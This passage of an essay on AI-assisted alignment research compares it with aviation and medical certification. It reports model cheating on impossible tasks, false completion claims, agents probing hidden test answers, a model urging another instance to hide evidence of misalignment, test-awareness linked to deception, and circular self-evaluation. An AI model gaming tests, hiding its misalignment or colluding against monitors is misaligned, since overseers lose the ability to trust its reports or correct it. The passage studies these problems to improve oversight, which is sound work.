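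The ten papers give some support to each side. All ten could pass the checks that Carlsmith relies on and still leave a 9% risk. But if researchers can test the shared assumption by experiment, they can remove most of that risk, as he would expect. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether researchers can find and test the assumptions behind many results before anyone relies on those results. Baker and colleagues' experiment shows that they sometimes can, but not how often.

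### Clinics use proxies too

Medicine has less ground truth than the contrast suggests. Screening is meant to prevent deaths from cancer, but doctors measure how often they find adenomas, as a proxy for cancers prevented. Hospitals often use the polyp rate as a proxy for the adenoma rate, because most endoscopy reporting systems do not routinely include laboratory results, as Murphy, Myers and colleagues (2020) explain in *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and polyp detection rate at endoscopy*. In the 2,964 procedures they studied, doctors found a polyp in 27% and an adenoma in 19%.

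A doctor could raise her polyp rate by removing more harmless growths. The adenoma rate is harder to inflate, but it varies with patients' age, sex and how well they prepared for the examination. Even cancers diagnosed after the examination are an imperfect measure of a doctor's attention. According to *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection*, about 50–60% of these interval cancers come from growths the doctor missed. The rest either come from growths the doctor did not fully remove or are new.

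A proxy can also become less reliable when a tool improves it directly. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (2026) describes a large study in which each 1% increase in the adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* reports that detection software raises this rate by 28%. Cancers may not fall in proportion, because doctors with high rates may also be more careful in other ways, such as removing growths completely, and software that draws boxes on a screen would not make other doctors more careful in those ways. An alignment researcher who trains a model to do well on an honesty test has a similar problem, because the score may rise without a matching rise in honesty.

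Clinics, unlike alignment researchers, can wait and count how many patients develop cancer. In the screening programme above, 1,236 people developed cancer after their colonoscopy and 211 of them died of it, but doctors could study what had happened and continue to improve. Investigators learned in the same way from flight 447, which killed 228 people. This feedback is safe only in the sense that the people running the system survive to correct it.

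Alignment researchers get some feedback of this kind from current models, so for everyday misbehaviour their field differs from medicine only in degree. If a model falsely claims to have finished a task, its user may find out, and the developer can try to fix the problem. A laboratory could also check whether models that do well on its honesty tests mislead users less often, much as the screening programme compared detection rates with cancers.

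The difference is greater for a capable model that hides its intentions until it can act on them successfully. A period without incidents would be consistent with either a safe model or a scheming model that was waiting. By the time researchers learned which one they had, it might be too late to correct anything.

### How a loss of skill could go unmeasured

Budzyń and colleagues could see that Polish doctors' detection rates had fallen because the clinics had a result for every examination. A laboratory would have trouble finding a standard for judging whether its researchers had become worse at interpreting evidence. Their colleagues may have lost the same skill, later papers may share the assumptions of earlier ones, and the agents can't serve as the standard because the researchers are supposed to be checking them.

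The laboratory might resort to measuring how often people agree with their agents, which could be seriously misleading. In a hypothetical case, an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions about experiments and gets 85 right. A researcher working alone also gets 85 right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. They agree on about 75 questions. If she investigates every disagreement, she could correct about 13 of the agent's 15 mistakes.

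After a year she has stopped thinking about the questions and accepts all the agent's answers, so she corrects none of its mistakes. She still gets 85 of the 100 right, so even a perfect answer key would show no fall in her score while she had the agent. Without an answer key, the laboratory sees only that agreement has risen from 75% to 100%, and it might conclude that both the researcher and the agent have improved.

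To detect the change, the laboratory would have to test her without the agent on questions with known answers. Planted errors are one source of such questions. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden objective and ask others to find it, as in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues that Carlsmith cites. The people who trained the model know the answer, but an objective trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

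Unpublished experiments are another possible source of ground truth. A researcher could predict their results without AI, and the laboratory could score her predictions when the results came in. The correct answers would not depend on her opinion or the agent's. As with planted errors, though, the laboratory would need many questions to detect a modest decline in skill, and one year's questions might be harder than another's.

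Asking a researcher to predict single experiments would not test whether she can tell when ten papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that comes closer, in which AI agents predict sets of events that depend on one another. A laboratory could give its researchers the same test, with and without their agents. The scores would measure how well the researchers combine related evidence, at least on events whose outcomes people can safely observe.

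## The research tool may be the thing studied, and may not be trustworthy

A laboratory that tests a researcher with and without her agents treats the agents as equipment, much as a clinic treats detection software. This is reasonable in a clinic, because the software is separate from the patient and has no aims of its own. Alignment researchers can't assume either is true of their agents, because the model they study may also write, run or grade the study, and its training may have made its mistakes hard to spot.

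Circularity and untrustworthiness are separate problems. A check can be circular without any deception, as when a carpenter checks a ruler against itself and inevitably finds it accurate. An agent can also be untrustworthy without circularity, for example if it exaggerates the results of an experiment on another company's model. A laboratory can remove circularity by switching to a different tool, but the new tool may be no more trustworthy.

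### Models that work on their own evaluations

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reported that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own capabilities this way, and that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It considered its standard training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one.

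The second reason depends on how good the tests behind it are. If the model helped maintain some of those tests, a clean result from them is less reassuring. The first reason avoids this problem because it concerns training methods in general.

People's judgement also mattered more to the release decision as the tests became too easy. Anthropic wanted to confirm that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tooling. Such a survey is useful only while the employees know the work well enough to judge.

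Using a model to study itself can cause errors even if the model has no hidden goals. If a model misunderstands a question and a second copy of it grades the answer, the copy will probably misunderstand the question in the same way and accept the wrong answer.

Anthropic's automation index of September 2026 is circular in a milder way, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work those models had done. If the models tend to overrate their contributions, the index is too high. But people could check a sample of the ratings against the original records, and a wrong figure would not directly make an unsafe model look safe.

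Anthropic has also used a model to review a safety assessment. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), an essay on the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment section and access to staff discussions. Anthropic asked the model to look for misrepresentations and omissions. The model replied that the section was a fair summary, but that some opening points were milder than the details below them. It added that the staff had worked under time pressure and would have liked longer to resolve some open questions. Anthropic printed the reply in full.

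This review seems useful, and readers would not otherwise have learned about the time pressure. But the model compared the draft with what the staff believed, so it could more easily find a place where the report departed from their discussions than a mistake they had all made.

### Each generation helps to certify the next

*Claude Opus 4.6*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system cards, lists the earlier model Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer in the evaluation of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview then reviewed the assessment of Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, both have a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". A person, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, still makes the final determination of risk.

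Bowkis and colleagues describe where this practice could lead. People first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. Each assessment has to establish that the new agent is safe and that people will be able to judge its research on the next one.

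Such a chain can work in principle. Engineers have long used machine tools to make more accurate machine tools. But they can measure the new tool's accuracy, whereas nobody can directly measure whether a model is scheming.

The risk also accumulates differently than it does with ordinary inspections. Suppose an airline inspects an aircraft every year, and each inspection has a 2% chance of missing a dangerous fault. Over ten years, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. But each inspector examines the aircraft afresh and will probably find whatever the last one missed, so the chance that the aircraft has an undetected fault at any given time stays near 2%.

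Now suppose a laboratory has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a scheming model at each of ten generations. The chance of at least one wrong approval is again 18%. This time the next assessment uses research done by the wrongly approved model, so the laboratory may never discover the mistake. In the worst case, there is an 18% chance that its current safety evidence derives from a scheming model's research. That chance would fall to about 10% if people outside the chain caught half of the wrong approvals using evidence that no agent had produced.

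Errors can also pass down the chain when no agent is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent the measures that later agents try to improve. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relies on it, like the missing verdicts in the invented script.

### Four sources of error

Research agents can go wrong for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different check.

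The simplest kind of failure is a random fault. A training run stops because a disk is full, or an agent miscopies a number. Repeating the work usually exposes the problem, since the same accident is unlikely to happen twice.

Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the tested model can tell what the test is for. A human researcher would probably not do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its purpose through wording that no reviewer would question. Repeating the work doesn't help much, because the agent may make the same mistake again. But once someone notices such a mistake, it is often easy to correct and add to a list of checks.

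A third source is training for human approval. If a developer rewards an agent for research that reviewers like, the agent learns to avoid errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they overlook. In an invented example, an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each round of training removes errors of each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

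| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| After one round | 26 | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 17 | 2 | 15 | 14% |

The training has helped, since the reviewers now miss 15 errors instead of 26. But the share they catch has dropped from 74% to 14%, though they are no less skilled. They would still score 74% on a planted-error test with the original mix of errors, so the laboratory would greatly overestimate how well they check the agent's real work. Gan and Gan's model assumes that errors do not depend on the organisation's current ability to catch them, but here they do.

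Real training could turn out worse, because an agent might learn to hide an obvious error instead of avoiding it, as the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment learned to hide its reward hacking.

Finally, a scheming model might deliberately deceive people, sabotaging research and behaving well whenever it expected scrutiny. Bowkis and colleagues set this possibility aside. They argue that honest agents could still produce a compelling but wrong safety assessment, because of their training and because the work is hard to judge. Someone who finds scheming far-fetched therefore still has reason to worry about the other three sources.

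### What certification was designed to catch

Regulators designed aircraft certification mainly for random faults and for mistakes by human designers. Under American and European rules, any failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause such a failure. Manufacturers meet this standard partly by duplicating equipment. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

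Software does not wear out, so engineers can't give it a failure rate in this way. They have to show that they have tested the code and that it meets its written requirements, with stricter demands where an error would be more dangerous. This works best when someone can write down what the software should do, and nobody has a complete set of written requirements for good alignment research.

Medical regulators rely more on trials. A company can show that doctors find more adenomas with its detection software, and a laboratory can confirm the findings. A trial can also catch mistakes that no doctor would make. If the software marks an air bubble as a polyp, that counts as a false alarm, whatever the reason for it. For the results to apply to later patients, the trial patients have to resemble them, and the software has to stay the same or change only in ways the regulator has agreed to.

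Medical device approval is less effective at catching errors shaped by human judgement. If doctors label the training images, the software may learn to ignore growths that doctors overlook. Researchers can find some of these growths by having a second doctor examine the patients, but only if that doctor sees what the first one missed.

| Source of error | Aircraft certification | Approval of medical devices |
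|---|---|---|
| Random fault | Designed for it | Designed for it |
| Mistakes unlike human ones | Catches some in testing | Catches them if the trial cases are representative |
| Errors shaped by human approval | Not designed for it | Catches some |
| Deliberate deception by the tool | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |

Both systems have rules against dishonest companies and against hackers. But they assume that the product itself has no stake in passing.

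A product can behave differently during a test than in normal use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test was running. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the cars' emissions on the road. People had written the software to cheat, and investigators could question them and read the code. An AI model could acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and its developers could not find it by reading code.

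### How often models cheat

Bowkis and colleagues cite two tests with impossible programming tasks to show that current models already make such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both figures are accurate but depend heavily on the test conditions.

All Things How reports that Opus 4.7's cheating rate fell from 45% to 12.5% when the testers added an instruction against cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, gives comparable figures for two other models.

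| Model | No instruction | Instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so each condition may have had only 40 attempts. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be chance. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction would be ten attempts, which is less likely to be chance.

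Telling a model not to cheat does not always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking* reports that, on impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated at a rate of 24% with a neutral prompt and 31.6% when instructed not to cheat. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction.

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results OpenAI published in the model's system card. The figure was 29%, up from 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It covers a single task, so it doesn't measure how often the model lies about its work in general. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

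Researchers fairly often give an agent an impossible task without knowing it, such as finding an effect that does not exist or answering a question that their data can't answer. The agent should then report that it failed. An agent that reports success on impossible programming tasks might also report an effect where there is none.

Newer models have improved on some of these measures. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, although it tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but more likely to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm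 from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because it was less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how many hours a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to half. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a forbidden strategy. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

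| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

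A laboratory would have little evidence for deciding how much research to delegate to this model. If the true figure is 11 hours, the laboratory should check a week-long project at several points. If the figure is 270 hours but the model reaches it by cheating, the laboratory should check even more carefully.

METR nevertheless found the results partly reassuring. The misconduct was fairly open, and OpenAI had noticed incidents in its own use of the model and reported them, so METR thought that the company would probably also detect more serious misalignment. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

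METR accepts that, by this argument, later models that misbehave much less may have become more honest or merely better at avoiding detection. Some of the reported incidents pointed toward the second possibility, since GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. The same question applies to Mythos 5.1, which made fewer false claims of completion. Anthropic also found it among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

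Doctors do not have this difficulty with detection software. If a new version misses fewer adenomas in a good trial, they do not have to wonder whether it has learned to hide its misses.

### Software that acted against its pilots

Cockpit automation has not always been transparent either. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The program relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

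On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew did not know about MCAS either, but they realised that something was moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. They cut the power to its motor and flew on by hand. Their skill was a check on a tool that was still giving commands. But they left important details out of their report to the maintenance staff, and the next crew faced the fault without that information.

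Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to respond, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed in March 2019 with 157 people on board. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Certification failed here partly because it relied on pilots' unaided skill. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that they would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within seconds. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had also deceived the FAA about the program, as the company admitted in a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors.

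So the contrast with aviation is weaker than it appears. MCAS, a cockpit program, acted against its users, who did not know it existed, and the regulator had been misled. But MCAS did not adapt to its overseers. It responded to a false reading the same way whether an airline crew or a test pilot was flying. Once investigators understood the fault, they could reproduce it, and Boeing could change the program to compare two sensors and act only once.

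A model's behaviour can depend on whether it appears to be under test. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity representing Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested, the model became somewhat more deceptive. In some transcripts it made up data, or inserted a fabricated security flaw into a program after failing to find a real one. Anthropic described the overall effect as modest, though slightly larger than in earlier models. The intervention may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment does not show exactly how the model behaves when it believes it is not being tested.

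Developers also retrain their models after finding problems. Retraining may fix a problem, or it may leave the problem in a form that the same test no longer detects. Boeing's engineers knew what they had changed in MCAS, but a developer who retrains a model has to infer the change from the model's behaviour and partial evidence about its internals.

### What would have to be true for the replies to work

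A laboratory could have different models check one another. If two models each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both. But if the second model misses 60% of the errors that get past the first, 12% will get past both. Models from different companies may learn from much of the same text and from similar human ratings, so their mistakes may overlap for the same reasons that their research results do. The laboratory could measure the overlap by giving both models the same planted errors, but the models might overlap more in which real errors they miss.

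This reply also depends on the checker reporting what it finds. The attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol to enlist another instance shows why a laboratory should not rely on copies of the same model. When two models disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and a researcher who no longer understands the work can only count how many models support each answer.

Agents' errors are mostly easy to catch today, since misaligned models often reveal their intentions in written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. This will stay reassuring only if errors remain easy to recognise as agents take on harder work, and only if models keep writing down their reasoning honestly. Mythos 5.1's greater control over its reasoning is a small warning sign that they may not.

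People also need time to check the work, and human review of code is already the bottleneck at Anthropic. A laboratory under pressure could remove the bottleneck by reviewing less, but then even errors that are easy to spot would get through.

A third reply, which I find the most promising of the three, is that researchers can measure a tool's dishonesty. Impossible tasks are a clever test because any claim of success is false, so the tester does not need to know the answer to a hard question. A laboratory could adapt the idea to research by removing any real effect from a dataset, giving the data to an agent, and counting how often the agent reports an effect.

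Such measurements help only if agents behave the same way in ordinary work, and models increasingly recognise tests. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 voiced at least a moderate suspicion of being in an alignment evaluation in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. On one test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, GPT-5.5 voiced this suspicion in 52% of samples. It performed almost perfectly on that test, but Apollo could not tell how much of that performance was due to its suspicion.

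Laboratories can also monitor an agent's real work, just as researchers measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars on the road. An agent has less reason to treat its ordinary work as a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But nobody knows the right answer in most ordinary work, so this figure includes only the cases that the monitoring detected.

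### Skill as a check on the tool

In the plants Bainbridge described, operators needed their skill mainly when the automation failed. Researchers whose agent might mislead them need their skill even while the agent appears to be working well, because they have to tell sound results from convincing mistakes. This would be true even in a laboratory that never lost access to its agents. Pilots already do some of this when they compare one altimeter with another, but a research agent, unlike an altimeter, might change its behavior in response to what its users notice.

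This strengthens the warning about deskilling and changes what people should practise. A researcher who regularly runs experiments by hand will be better prepared for an outage. To check an agent, she also has to know how agents go wrong, which she can learn only by studying their mistakes. Laboratories would need to keep updating this training, because errors shaped by human approval shift towards whatever reviewers currently overlook.

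They also need some evidence untouched by any agent. People could write a small part of each evaluation themselves and read a random sample of the raw transcripts. Suppose a model that grades transcripts has wrongly passed 2% of them. A researcher who can recognise every error has to read about 150 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. If she has lost enough skill to recognise only half of the errors, she has to read about 300. If the agent's errors now occur only where she does not know to look, no amount of reading will be enough.

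## Judging new ideas is not monitoring a familiar process

A researcher who checks transcripts for known kinds of misbehaviour is monitoring. She compares what an agent did with a normal state she already knows, much as a captain checks the speed and height of an approach. If an agent gives her a new theory of why models deceive people, she has no normal state to compare it with, so she has to judge whether the theory is right and whether it is worth having. Many of the research results that matter most for safety need this kind of judgement, whereas the argument from aviation assumes that supervisors mostly monitor.

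### Attentive people can judge badly

Someone monitoring a familiar process usually fails by not noticing something. Little happens for a long time, their attention drifts, and they miss the one abnormal reading. People judging new ideas can pay full attention and still get them wrong.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe Kahneman's work as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training, partly by interviewing them. He felt he knew the candidates and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about individual candidates afterwards. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

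People's judgments can also be inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used a personality test to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's 11 scales, then tested both the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model contained only its clinician's own way of weighing the scales, so it must have done better by applying it more consistently.

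Sometimes a whole field misjudges an idea. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a pattern with fivefold symmetry in a crystal, which the accepted theory of periodic crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. Shechtman had discovered quasicrystals, and he won a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

Shorter shifts and staff rotation help people who monitor, but they would not have helped in any of these cases. Boredom still matters to researchers because supervising agents also involves monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. A researcher who has to judge forty new ideas in a morning may similarly start skimming for obvious faults.

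Some of the biases that Mitchell and colleagues list affect judgement directly. Users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and they agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer could reduce the second bias by looking at the data and writing down a conclusion before reading the agent's.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein had studied people whose intuition works remarkably well, and Kahneman had studied intuitive mistakes. They expected to disagree about experts, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert sees reliably predict certain outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that feeling confident is not a reliable sign of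 being accurate.

Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. They usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. This worked because flames spread through buildings in regular ways and the commanders had more than ten years of experience. Chess masters also recognise good moves quickly, because they have learned an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

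An environment can be regular without being predictable every time. *Expertise*, an online explanation of the argument, gives the example of poker, where even a good player loses many hands. It contrasts poker with the stock market, where prices should already reflect public information, so there are few reliable cues to learn.

Parts of alignment research meet both conditions. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may sense from the shape of a curve that something is broken, and she can often find out within hours whether she was right. It is much harder for her to judge whether a new honesty test will still work on a far more capable model. The cues may change from one generation of models to the next, and she may not get a clear answer for years, if ever. If she judged 20 such ideas a year and learned how half of them turned out, she would have only 100 outcomes to learn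 from after ten years. She might still feel as sure about the honesty test as she does about the broken run.

Her reputation wouldn't settle the matter. Kahneman and Klein say that researchers often identify experts by asking their colleagues, but the two want evidence that the colleagues' opinion reflects real success. Firefighters can point to a fire that would have spread less under a better commander, but safety assessments have no comparable outcomes to point to.

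This weakens one part of the warning about deskilling. People can't lose a skill they never had, so a laboratory worried that its researchers will lose their intuition should first find out which of their intuitions were reliable. Where feedback was poor, it may do better to replace intuition with calculation. Kahneman recommended this in an early study with Amos Tversky, after finding that even people who had written statistics textbooks chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition.

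### Research that people can only think about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is correct. They can't judge conceptual research mainly by experiments or formal proof, so they have to rely on "just thinking about it".

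For example, a researcher might ask whether a model that misleads users only by omission counts as deceptive. No experiment can settle this, although every experiment on deception assumes an answer. Arguments about which dangers to prepare for are also partly conceptual, as is much of a safety case.

Carlsmith considers this the hardest kind of research to evaluate because people have a poor record at it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he sees much less consensus and clear progress than in science. The record may look worse than it is, because once philosophers make a question testable, it tends to move into a science and stop counting as philosophy. But a laboratory that has to decide this year can't wait for its questions to become testable.

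He suggests that people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's plan can still ask where she trained and how her earlier patients did. The equivalent for an AI system would be evidence about how it behaves on tasks that people can check, though this faces the difficulties with untested tasks and scheming described above. He is less sure how far AI assistance can extend people's ability to evaluate the research directly. Helping average online workers evaluate new work in string theory, for instance, seems hard to him.

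### Agents with a score to improve

Agents have done well on alignment problems that come with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

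The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(trained model − weak teacher) / (best possible − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit unlimited answers for scoring, but a gap this large is hard to explain by more attempts alone.

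The score could still mislead. Some agents worked out the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to evaluate to see which ones worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

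The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that a better adaptation might have worked, but the trial shows that someone still has to judge whether a high score will carry over to other settings.

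Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to retrain a small model. They had up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one processor.

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark hidden and tested the chosen methods in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

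The agents reduced all ten failures, and the leading method for each beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the simulated conversations, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

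Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The hidden benchmark and the conversations are therefore better evidence than the winning scores that the methods work.

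Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. On problems where a score measures success well, a researcher's sense of what to try first may therefore add little, and a laboratory may not need to preserve it.

People still had to decide what to measure. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve results on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. They also warn that their results may not apply to work that people can't score reliably.

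### Agents with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions without a score, each the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled, which is close to alignment research. The other asked how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data is facing unfamiliar data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

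Both papers failed, scoring 2 out of 6 (reject) and 1 (strong reject). The reviewers liked the literature reviews and thought the early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments and wrote up the negative results as if they were conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five.

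A reviewing agent read the authoring agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The authoring agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

The human reviewers helped mainly by recognising that a few flaws, such as hand-picked examples, ruined the papers. The reviewing agent listed these flaws among many minor complaints. Knowing which objection matters most may be a large part of good judgement. The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so their judgement may have come from doing the research, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test experts without that experience.

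The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one project, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, though the original authors did not grade that attempt.

| Study | How the researchers judged success | Result |
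|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A score on preference data | Agents 0.97, people 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks, then simulated conversations | All ten failures reduced |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Judgement by authors who had studied the question | Both papers rejected |

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in Chen and colleagues' study but failed in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiments. A likely reason is that an agent with a score can quickly see whether an idea has worked, so it can recover from poor choices by trying again. The two studies also had different standards for success, since a method can improve a benchmark without being worth a paper at a leading conference.

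### How well reviewers agree

A few reviewers' verdicts mean little if other reviewers would have disagreed. NeurIPS tested for such disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

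These figures fit together if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. Suppose two committees read the same 100 papers, accept 24 each and disagree on 24:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 12 | 12 |
| First committee rejects | 12 | 64 |
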